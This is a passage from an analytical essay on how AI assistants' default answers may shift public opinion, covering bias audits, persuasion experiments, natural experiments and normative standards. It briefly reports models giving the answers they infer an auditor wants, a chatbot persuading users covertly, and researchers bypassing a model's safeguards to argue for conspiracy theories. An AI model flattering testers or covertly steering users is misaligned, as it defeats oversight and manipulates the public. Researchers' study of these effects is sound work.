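Depending on the baseline, the same summaries have moved the public towards the strikers, away from them, or not at all. Measuring what AI has done to public opinion requires a baseline without AI. The fairest baseline for deciding whether a developer should have acted differently is a model it could have released instead, such as one it had trained and tested for balance.

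The choice of baseline also matters with real data. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, the gap between the two parties' average answers hardly changed from its starting point after policy conversations with a model (+0.03 points). But the gap had shrunk by 0.31 points in the earlier deliberative polls, so the conversations left the parties about a third of a point further apart than deliberation did.

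Anyone who tests a chatbot's answers also needs a baseline. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) used both an equal split and external benchmarks, which can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, if the largest of ten parties has 30% of the vote and gets 20% of a chatbot's mentions, its share of mentions is twice an equal share but two-thirds of its share of the vote.

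### Reach, exposure, effect and persistence

Researchers can estimate drift in parts and multiply them:

drift = reach × exposure × effect per exposure × persistence.

Reach is the share of the public that uses assistants. Exposure is the average number of relevant answers each user reads. Effect is how far one answer shifts a reader's opinion, in standard deviations. Persistence is the share of that shift that remains at the time of measurement.

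Suppose half of adults use assistants and a tenth of those users ask about strikes once in a given month. Each answer moves its reader by 0.14 SD, as Shu and colleagues' default summaries did, and 60% of the effect is left three weeks later, as in the social media pilot. The public moves by

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.14 × 0.6 = 0.0042 SD,

or less than 0.2 percentage points near an even split. Multiplying averages like this assumes that the people who read the most answers are as easy to move as everyone else. Velez and colleagues expect the opposite for politics, because the people who raise it with a chatbot are probably the most engaged, and their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change.

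A field experiment can measure the last three parts together. The 0.034 SD from eight weeks of stealth persuasion is an average over everyone in the group, including people who never saw the message, so only reach is missing. If 40% of adults use assistants and use shifts them by 0.034 SD in one direction, the population moves by

0.40 × 0.034 = 0.0136 SD,

or about half a percentage point near an even split. Reach could be somewhat higher, since about half of US adults say they ever use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). With that figure the shift would be 0.017 SD, or 0.7 points.

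The weakest part of this estimate is "in one direction". Because the stealth chatbot opposed each user's own view, opponents of a universal basic income moved 0.057 SD towards it, while supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it. With 519 people in the first group and 903 in the second, the average moved by roughly

(519 × 0.057 − 903 × 0.022) ÷ 1,422 ≈ 0.007 SD

towards a basic income, about a fifth of the headline figure. (That is too small to distinguish from zero.)

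The direction of real defaults can vary, even though they don't oppose each user on purpose. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's average leaning can differ from its leaning on a particular topic. A model that is liberal overall might be conservative on climate change, so a researcher who expected it to make people more liberal on that topic would look for a shift in the wrong direction. Vivek (2026) also reports, in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, that six chatbots handled political questions very differently. The half-point estimate is therefore better read as applying to one topic on which the popular models share a lean than to politics in general.

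### Why surveys struggle

Half a point could decide a close referendum, but an ordinary survey would almost certainly miss it. Researchers usually want a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. To achieve this, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%). With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) SD, so an effect of δ requires

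n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ² ≈ 15.7 ÷ δ².

| Shift | Points near an even split | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 SD | 4 | 1,570 |
| 0.034 SD | 1.4 | 13,600 |
| 0.0136 SD | 0.5 | 85,000 |

Pew's October survey about chatbots and the elections had 5,273 respondents. The smallest shift that two surveys of that size could reliably detect is about 0.055 standard deviations, four times the shift in the worked estimate.

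Even polling 85,000 people before a new default and 85,000 after it would show at most that opinion had changed, not that the default had changed it. A recession or a bitter strike at a large employer could easily move opinion about strikes by half a point in the same months. The result would also shift if strikers' supporters became slightly more willing to answer polls, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for that.

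Randomized experiments can establish cause, and they can also manage with fewer people. One way to reduce the sample is to study only users. Including the 60% of adults who don't use assistants dilutes the effect from 0.034 to 0.0136 SD, which multiplies the required sample by more than six. Another way is to ask the same people beforehand. Two groups of the size Velez and colleagues had at the end would normally give a standard error of about 0.040 SD, but theirs was 0.018, probably because they could adjust for people's earlier answers. A standard error that small would normally require a sample nearly five times as large.

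### Testing the answers

Testing a chatbot's answers is much cheaper than measuring people's opinions. A newspaper's rivals can read its front page and object to it, but conversations with AI are private. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* that this privacy makes a shared slant harder to detect and correct. Testers avoid the problem by asking the chatbot questions themselves.

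OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On motherhood, the neutral version is "Are young moms happy?", while the charged conservative one asks why so many young women are "brainwashed". GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

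- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias appeared mainly in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

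These scores measure how biased an answer is, but not in which direction. Suppose 1,000 strike summaries each score 0.05. If half favour the strikers and half favour the mayor, their effects roughly cancel out, but if all favour the strikers, the effects add up. The average score is 0.05 in both cases. OpenAI also left out answers that rely on web search, and the student may well have received one of those.

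The company then graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses, including recipes and computer code, showed any sign of political bias. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) quotes OpenAI figures of about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, so 0.01% would be 1.8 million responses a week. Zu found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million publicly available conversations. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar, up to about 0.26% of its political answers would show bias. That is still a low rate, but a grader looking for visible faults in one answer at a time might pass every strike summary. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because they don't have access to the traffic.

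Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how helpfully models answered each side of 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The conditions weren't identical, since GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt and the others ran with theirs.

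The student asked what happened in Seattle, not for a case for or against the strikers, so her question has no opposite to pair it with. A model could write equally good essays for both sides and still open every neutral summary with the shipyard workers' pay. Anthropic's test also gives every topic equal weight, however rarely people ask about it, so its scores don't measure how much slant people are exposed to. The company acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that its test covers mainly US politics and only the first answer in a conversation.

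Both companies relied on AI graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they miss the same things. The two models also disagreed about Llama 4, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

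Human readers can check the graders. Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. Such ratings can show that readers in both parties notice a slant, but the student's problem is a slant she doesn't notice.

### What outside audits can add

Researchers in Denmark tested models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, in February and March 2026. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that every model's answers to a questionnaire for election candidates placed it at the political centre or to the left. The team then created fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates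 and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some never recommended the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

Those two results don't fully match, because Liberal Alliance is a right-wing party. A model's own answers to a questionnaire are therefore a poor guide to which parties gain from its advice. The recommendations are closer to something that could change a vote, but the voters were fictitious, so the audit can't show whether a real Dane would have followed the advice.

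A more basic problem is that a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only a sentence about the person asking. On 70–77% of the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, the models' usual answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. That share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

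The models may have been adapting their answers to the tester. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe the likely asker, 94% of the answers mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. The models still lean left when nobody states a political identity, but to estimate drift, an auditor has to weight the answers by who actually asks.

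To see how much this could matter, take a model whose answers are closer to Democrats' on 73% of questions by default, on 30% for avowed conservatives and on 89% for avowed progressives. If a tenth of users reveal each identity, the average is

0.8 × 73 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 89 ≈ 70%.

If 40% reveal each identity, it falls to about 62%. Few people announce their party before asking about Seattle, so the default figure may be about right for the strike. It would be less reliable for an assistant that remembers months of political conversation.

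### The model tested and the product people use

Most researchers send their questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly. The public uses apps and websites, where companies add system prompts, memory, search and filters, and may route a question to a different model.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied whether chatbots encourage delusions and conspiracy theories, using 56 long conversations with two models, half through the API and half through the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as on the website. GPT-5 differed less, and in the other direction, so no simple correction would convert one set of results into the other. The paper also compared its October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with another project's from August, and found that the balance of good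 and bad behaviour had reversed, although the model's name was the same.

A larger comparison suggests that outsiders can't make API results match the website's by copying its settings. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the website. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but worse on the website (90.8% against 93.9%). Adding system prompts that had circulated publicly narrowed the average gap in accuracy between the API and the website only from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

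Neither team measured political slant, so the gap might be smaller for history summaries. Still, an auditor who accuses a company of slanting its product should test the product. The Center for Information Technology Policy did so in its election audit, in which ChatGPT users asked the questions from their own accounts. Automated tests of a website are slower and may break the company's terms of service, so companies have some control over who checks them.

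### Changing what people use

Tests of an assistant's answers don't measure how much those answers affect readers. The best way to measure that is to randomly assign people to different assistants and survey them for weeks, as Velez and colleagues did with their own chatbot. Because the assignment is random, a difference in opinion between the groups at the end must come from the assistants or from chance, and researchers can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference that large.

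Outsiders can't change ChatGPT's defaults, but they could pay some people to use ChatGPT for two months and others to use Grok. This would estimate the difference between the two products but miss any slant they share. If both moved their users' opinions 0.05 standard deviations towards the strikers in a labour dispute, the experiment would show no difference. Adding a third group that gave up assistants altogether would reveal the shared slant, although its members would also lose everything else assistants do, and some would probably cheat.

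### Events that changed access or use

Sometimes an accident or a government decision assigns people to groups, which researchers call a natural experiment. Several involving AI have already occurred, but none of those described here measured what people believe, and apparently no published one has.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began on 31 March 2023 and lasted about four weeks, is the clearest case. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) also looked at developers' output. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizeable but brief fall in output, and attributed the recovery to people getting around the block with tools such as Tor, which hides a user's location. An opinion survey during the ban would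 also have included people who got around the block, and far fewer people used chatbots then.

Outages are harder to anticipate, so they are harder to avoid. *AIDA* (2026) lists 5,868 separate incidents at 30 AI and computing providers between January 2025 and October 2026, though it uses them to study cryptocurrency markets. Outages are probably too short to reveal an effect on opinion. If an effect of 0.034 SD built up evenly over eight weeks, a one-day outage would change opinions by about 0.0006 SD, and a study would need more than 40 million people per group to detect it.

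Model updates offer the closest measure of how an assistant's defaults affect opinion, because they change the defaults themselves and last for months. Everyone usually gets an update at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to isolate, but researchers could compare the assistant's users with people who use its competitors, provided that nothing else affected the two groups differently. Qiu and colleagues' study of version changes measured the diversity of people's messages, not their opinions.

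Zu compared conversations from just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. Americans' political messages became more opinionated, more emotional and more extreme, while those from other countries didn't. The election result caused this change, but researchers could use the same method with the date of an assistant's update. They would still be measuring what people type, and only a small minority of the political conversations Zu studied contained an explicit opinion.

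When an event happens in some states before others, the later states can serve as a comparison group. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and found that the primaries increased political use of Claude. The same comparison couldn't show whether Claude shifted opinions, because a primary also brings advertisements, canvassers and news coverage. A company could create a much better test by launching a new default in some states before others.

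*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring opinions. It analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum, scoring each by how closely its wording matched that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' became more conservative. The average change would move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their own side. Comments also became less hostile.

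The researchers ran several checks to rule out the 2022 midterm elections and wider trends on Reddit. But they measured people's posts rather than their beliefs, and the shift was concentrated among less active users, whose comments showed more signs of AI writing. Comments that seemed AI-assisted tended to echo the post they replied to. Some people may therefore have posted more partisan text without becoming more partisan. If so, the findings are evidence about ChatGPT's writing as much as about its users' beliefs.

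### Matching opinions with usage logs

In a panel survey, researchers ask the same people about their opinions repeatedly. If the participants also shared their chatbot histories, researchers could see who had asked about strikes, what answer they got and whether their opinion changed afterwards.

People can already download their ChatGPT histories and donate them to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, then surveyed them about their demographics and how often and why they used chatbots. Adding political questions before and after several months of use would turn this into the kind of panel needed to study drift, though it would be limited to heavy users who are willing to share their conversations.

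Such a panel could compare how much each person's opinions changed on subjects they had asked about with how much they changed on other subjects. This controls for differences between people, such as age or party, but not for the reason they asked. Someone might look up the Seattle strike because their own workplace is about to vote on one, and that vote could change their mind whatever the chatbot wrote. A panel is therefore better for measuring how much slanted text people read than for proving that the text changed their opinions.

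### Why one company's share is hard to find

Even if researchers overcame all this and established that default outputs had moved opinion by 0.1 SD, they would still have to work out whose outputs did it.

Many people use more than one assistant. In February 2026, 44% of US adults said they had ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). These shares add up to 116%, and only about half of adults use chatbots, so the average user has tried at least two.

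Suppose a student reads similar summaries from ChatGPT and Gemini, and either one alone would have shifted her opinion by 0.1 SD, as much as the two did together. Each company can truthfully say that its product made no difference, yet her opinion wouldn't have shifted if she had read neither summary. One could assign each company half the effect, much as some courts have divided damages by market share, but that would divide responsibility without measuring what each product did.

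Influence also spreads to people who don't use assistants. In the Reddit study, civility improved even in comments that people seemed to have written themselves, which suggests that some users were adapting to a change in tone around them. Spread of this kind makes comparisons between users and non-users misleading. Suppose that 40% of a town uses an assistant and moves by 0.10 SD, and that the other 60% moves by 0.04 SD after talking to them. The town has moved by

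0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.064 SD.

A researcher who treated the non-users as unaffected would see a difference of 0.06 SD, multiply it by 40% and report 0.024 SD. Giving different defaults to whole towns instead of individuals would capture most of the spread from users to non-users, but the study would need many towns.

Models also learn from one another's text. If thousands of people post strike summaries written by one company's assistant, a second company may collect them as training data, and its model may end up with the same slant. The first company then influences people who have never used its product. To measure this, the second company would have to remove the AI-written text from its training data, train the model again and compare the answers. Only that company could run this test, and it couldn't be sure of finding all the text.

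A slanted answer is much easier to trace to one AI system than a change in public opinion is. Anyone can ask the ChatGPT app about the Seattle strike a few hundred times and count how many answers open by favouring the strikers, and OpenAI can't attribute those answers to Google. This is a practical reason to hold developers responsible for their systems' outputs, even if nobody can calculate how much each developer contributed to the shift in opinion.

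### What only developers can see

Developers have the full record of what people asked and what the assistant answered. They know which version of the model, system prompt and memory produced each answer, and whether the user was in one of the company's own tests. They also have the training data and the versions they decided not to release. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) acknowledges that data on real use is "concentrated in a handful of labs".

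Anthropic has begun to share some data on conversations with Claude. In spring 2026 it let three outside groups study about 250,000 conversations each, and gave up any right to block inconvenient findings. The groups never saw the conversations themselves. They wrote questions, which Claude answered for every conversation, and received totals and short descriptions with the smallest categories left out. They had to test their questions on a public collection of conversations first, and some that worked there produced misleading categories for real Claude conversations. None of the groups studied political opinion. Totals like these could show how often people ask about strikes and perhaps which way the answers lean, but researchers can't link them to survey responses from the same people.

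Developers also lack important data. They don't know what their users read elsewhere or what those users' friends think, and they don't know what users believe unless they ask. A company that collected its users' political opinions would alarm people, with good reason.

A randomized test of two defaults avoids most of this difficulty if an independent team surveys the users. The developer would tell the team only which default, A or B, each consenting user had. The team could then compare the two groups' average opinions without reading any chats, and the developer would never learn what any user thinks of the strikers.

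## Whether a shift in public opinion is a harm

A randomized test could show that one default moved opinion further than another, but not whether the shift was harmful. Public opinion changes all the time, and some changes are improvements. It would be odd to blame anyone if AI assistants led more people to believe true things.

### The case that the drift is good

The philosopher Dan Williams makes this case in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay published on his site Conspicuous Cognition on 3 March 2026. He describes the effect of language models on public opinion as "technocratising", a word Language Log traces to the essay.

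Williams argues that social media let people bypass the editors and officials who used to decide what reached the public. Popular ideas that elites had kept out, including conspiracy theories and quack medicine, then found a large audience. Language models, he writes, "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). He thinks AI companies have a commercial reason to keep it that way, because they are competing to sell expert-level intelligence, and partisan or false answers would make the product worse and expose them to lawsuits and bad publicity.

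He also expects models to persuade people better than human experts do. According to a summary of the essay on the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he thinks it helps that a model can answer each person's own questions, never gets tired, and doesn't talk down to anyone. The essay builds on Matthews's *Pro-social media*, which gives language models "one cheer" for bringing people's pictures of reality closer together.

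On this view, a default that leans towards expert opinion benefits the public. Williams expects only an effect "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism more than any change in the information people get. He also concedes, as Hvylya reports, that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that models might reduce the diversity of ideas in society.

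Roper objects that the public would only be exchanging media owners for the owners of AI companies, who have less interest in holding the powerful to account. I think the comparison with social media is a bigger problem. It suits someone who used to get their news from angry videos, but the student asking about the Seattle strike would probably have read an encyclopedia. The fairest baseline for judging a developer is still another model it could have released, because the existence of worse sources doesn't excuse faults in the developer's own model.

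### What people learn from AI summaries

Williams could point to two experiments in *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by experts at the University of Washington, then answered factual questions. Those who read the ChatGPT summary scored 0.48 standard deviations higher. The second experiment, with about 1,900 participants, added the 1968 student protests and used Wikipedia for comparison, and the difference was the same. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the AI text did better than about 68% of the Wikipedia readers.

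The design of the first experiment favoured the AI because the researchers gave ChatGPT the questions and answers and told it to cover them. In the second, all the texts answered the questions, but readers answered only three about each event, straight after reading. The researchers suspect that the AI texts did well because they were easier to read.

The second experiment appears to be the one in which Shu and colleagues measured opinions, since the events, the versions and the number of readers all match. If so, readers of the default summaries learned more, and their opinions also moved 0.14 SD in a liberal direction. But the deliberately liberal and conservative summaries also beat Wikipedia on recall, and readers of the conservative ones did slightly better than the rest. The gain in knowledge therefore didn't depend on the slant, and a developer could reduce the slant while keeping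 the gain.

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports less favorable results from seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants who learned about a topic from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than those who used web search, even when the core facts were the same. They also offered fewer concrete facts and gave advice that was more alike, according to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*.

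The two sets of results are compatible because Karell and colleagues compared one finished text with another, whereas people who search the web have to find and combine sources themselves. The AI summary probably leaves a student better off than reading only Wikipedia would, but worse off than comparing a union's history with the mayor's own account.

### What dialogue does to conspiracy beliefs

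The other main evidence for Williams is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In this study, 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and hardly responded to evidence.

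Here the AI was told to persuade people, so the result doesn't measure what default outputs do. The same ability can also strengthen belief in conspiracies. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers bypassed a model's safeguards and told it to argue for a conspiracy theory. Belief rose by 13.6 points, about as much as debunking lowered it. Debunking had an advantage only in producing very large shifts. In the debunking group, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for the conspiracy.

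So the good effect depends on what companies make their models argue for, and on whether there is an expert view to pass on. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested debunking within days of two events. The debunking increased trust in the official explanation of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. It had no detectable effect on trust in the official explanation of the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, perhaps because there was no clear one yet.

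### Truth

The simplest test of a shift in opinion is whether it brought people closer to the truth. Suppose the public's average guess is that 20,000 workers joined the Seattle strike, and chatbots move it to 50,000. The real number was about 65,000, so the shift is an improvement, even if every reader moved in the same direction without noticing.

But if the public's average rating of how justified the strikers were moves from 5.0 to 5.2, there is no correct figure to compare it with. Historians can establish what the shipyard workers earned and whether anyone was hurt, but they have no special authority on how to weigh fair pay against the disruption of a city. Expert consensus therefore can't show whether a shift on such a question is good or bad.

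People can also easily confuse the political centre with what the evidence supports. Burn-Murdoch wrote that chatbots nudge people towards "more moderate and expert-aligned stances". The blog post *Popular Tropes* (From Arse to Elbow, 2026) objects that this assumes one leads to the other, and gives climate change as a counterexample. A position halfway between climate scientists and people who deny that the planet is warming is moderate but wrong. A model that pulled everyone towards it would make the deniers' beliefs more accurate, but would make the beliefs of people who agree with the scientists less accurate.

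True sentences can also lead readers to false beliefs. A reader who learns about the strikers' kitchens and the lack of violence, but not that the unions went back to work without gaining anything, may conclude that the strike succeeded. Under the truth standard, that shift is a harm even though the summary contains no error. The standard allows any shift towards an established fact, however it came about, and doesn't apply to pure disputes of value.

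To avoid those disputes, Hewitt and colleagues propose judging a model's influence by whether it moves people the way a deliberative poll does. They reason that balanced briefings and discussion are a legitimate way to change someone's mind. This lets researchers assess influence without first deciding which policy is right, but someone still has to decide what counts as a balanced briefing. The comparison also covers only the views people end up with, and someone can arrive at the view she would have reached by deliberating without having deliberated.

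### Autonomy

People can be wronged by the way someone changes their mind, even if the new belief is true. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them.

The strike summary doesn't fit either description well. It isn't deceptive, but the student can inspect only the facts it contains, not how the model selected them.

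The influence can't be wrong merely because she doesn't notice it. A friend's choice of words affects how people hear every story he tells, and few of them notice. Klenk, who thinks manipulation is careless but not necessarily hidden, would agree that secrecy isn't the main problem. The philosopher John Christman proposed a more useful test, which is that a desire is a person's own only if she would not have resisted the process that produced it, had she paid attention to that process. The same test can apply to beliefs.

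The student would probably be satisfied to learn that the summary opens with pay because most historians think pay caused the strike. She would probably want to look again if she learned that a slim majority of raters had happened to like that opening and that training had magnified their preference. The second process bypasses her judgement in a way that the first doesn't, even if the two summaries are identical.

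On this test, noticing matters because it gives people the chance to object. Labelling a text as AI-written wouldn't give them that chance, because the label doesn't show which way the text leans. (In the second experiment by Karell and colleagues, labels didn't significantly change how much people learned from the AI summaries.) Published tests of a model's slant would do more, because a journalist or a teacher could read them even if most users never did.

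The autonomy standard permits the debunking dialogues of Costello and colleagues, even though they were deliberate and changed people's views a great deal, because the persuasion was open and backed by reasons. It can also permit honest argument for a view that turns out to be wrong. It rules out stealth persuasion, and it rules out a default slant if readers would reject the influence once they understood it. Nobody seems to have studied how many readers would reject it.

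### Diversity

It might be bad for everyone to believe the same thing, even if the belief is true and each person would endorse how they came by it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that an opinion society silences may be true or may contain part of the truth. He added that even a true opinion turns into a prejudice if nobody contests it, because people forget the reasons for it.

A default output doesn't prevent anyone from speaking, and the union's history of the strike is still in the library, but Mill wanted more than freedom from censorship. He thought people had to hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them, and that a teacher's summary was not enough. A chatbot that fairly sets out the mayor's case against the strikers is in that teacher's position. Even a perfectly balanced assistant would therefore fall short of what Mill wanted if people stopped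 listening to anyone else.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add a mathematical reason, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one assistant, the majority is right only as often as the assistant. An assistant that was right 90% of the time would therefore make each person more accurate but reduce the majority's accuracy from about 98% to 90%.

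This argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Real voters share newspapers and friends, so their mistakes were never independent. And if each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and copying the assistant is a large improvement. Williams could reasonably reply that some subjects, such as popular conspiracy theories, are closer to this case, where each person is more likely to be wrong than right.

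### How a community can agree too early

Unlike Condorcet's voters, who answer once, researchers keep gathering evidence, and what they believe affects what they look for. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), where scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks more promising, then updates their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

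Suppose five doctors have an old treatment that cures half of patients and a new one that, unknown to them, cures 60%. Each tries the new treatment on ten patients and gives it up if fewer than half recover. Each doctor has about a 17% chance of giving up the better treatment because of bad luck.

If the doctors keep their results to themselves for now, all five give up with a probability of

0.166⁵ ≈ 0.00013,

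or about 1 in 8,000. If they pool their results at once, they all look at the same 50 patients and all give up together if fewer than 25 recover. The chance of that is about 5.7%, or 1 in 17.

Pooling lowers each doctor's risk of being mistaken from 17% to 5.7%, but it makes the group far more likely to abandon the better treatment altogether. Once everyone has gone back to the old treatment, nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. Unlike the feedback loop behind the lock-in hypothesis, this doesn't require an AI that learns from its users.

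Zollman's real example is stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, researchers mostly abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The idea was right, but they didn't take it up again until the 1980s. Zollman thinks disagreement should last long enough for the evidence to come in, and then end. If the five doctors never compared notes, some of them would keep using the worse treatment for the rest of their careers.

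Popular assistants could have the same effect as pooling too soon if they all presented an open question as nearly settled. A city considering a trial of a basic income might drop it because every official had read the same discouraging summary. The student fits the model less well, because she won't run an experiment on general strikes whatever she believes. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that even among scientists, less communication helps only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the problem is hard and the evidence is thin.

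Under Zollman's version of the diversity standard, convergence on an open question is a harm, even if the shared answer is correct. Convergence is acceptable once the evidence has settled the question, as it has on the number of strikers. A shift that moves everyone equally in one direction is also acceptable, because the spread of opinion stays the same. Drift that makes each side more extreme would be acceptable too, if spread were all that mattered. Mill would have objected to that drift, because people whose assistants keep agreeing with them don't have to deal with anyone else's arguments.

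### Whether the public is still deciding for itself

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think that AI models can weaken collective self-determination even when the models are well behaved and the resulting opinions are sound. They define collective self-determination as "a society's capacity to articulate its own interests" and to realise them through accountable institutions. They argue that this capacity is weakened if people come to agree because a few models share the same built-in assumptions, rather than because people have considered the same evidence.

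Suppose an update to a popular assistant raises support for a good new law on strikes from 48% to 52%, and voters approve the law in a referendum. The voters formally made the decision, but it went that way because of an update that nobody voted on. The next update could reverse the result for no better reason.

One objection to calling such a shift a harm is that no public has ever formed its opinions unaided. Americans in the 1960s got much of their news from three television networks that nobody had elected. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues respond that people watched the news and then did other things, whereas assistants are involved in work, personal decisions and casual conversation all day. This difference is a reason for concern, but their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure any loss of self-determination.

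*AI and Democratic Publics* argues that scholars of AI and democracy have concentrated too much on ideal deliberation and should instead study lasting publics and the feedback loops they depend on. For default outputs, this more practical approach would mean asking whether unions, parties and local associations can find out what assistants tell people and get a bad default changed. AI might even help such groups. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes an optimistic scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. That would give laypeople more power, whereas Williams expects experts to gain it.

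A good deal of influence is compatible with self-determination in this sense, as long as people can detect it and push back. Drift that they can't detect or reverse violates their self-determination, even if most of them would welcome its direction.

### Why the Yale findings count as an incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor of harm from AI. Its entry *AI Chatbot Biases Influence Public Political Opinions* covers work by Shu, Karell and their colleagues at Yale. The entry classes the findings as an "incident", meaning that harm is already occurring, rather than a "hazard", meaning that it might occur later. The stated reasons are that GPT-4o's summaries harm communities indirectly by shaping how society sees things, and that researchers have measured the shift in opinion.

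The text is AI-generated, and the page warns readers not to take it as the official view of the OECD or its members. The text also treats a measured change in opinion as a harm without explaining what was bad about the change. By that logic, talking 2,190 people out of some of their belief in conspiracy theories would be an incident too. The Yale team also showed a change in opinion only among people who had agreed to take part in a study. "Hazard" seems the better label until someone shows that default outputs have shifted opinion outside an experiment and gives a reason to object to the shift.

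The reason could come from any of the four standards, but they don't rule out the same things. A default that led everyone to believe the correct number of strikers would meet the truth standard and fail none of the others badly. If emphasis that readers don't notice makes them more sympathetic to the strikers, the truth standard doesn't apply unless they also come to believe something false. The main objection to such emphasis is about autonomy. I would give that objection the most weight on contested questions, because nobody has to know the right answer to make it.

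### Credit for good drift and blame for bad

A developer can honestly take credit for making the public better informed only if its assistant caused the improvement and the company controlled what the assistant did and could foresee the result. Blame depends on the same conditions, so a company that takes credit for a fall in conspiracy beliefs can't then describe a slant in its assistant's history summaries as an accident.

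It is very hard to trace a change in public opinion to one company's assistant, whether the change is welcome or unwelcome. A developer that cites this difficulty when critics complain should not take credit for welcome changes in its publicity.

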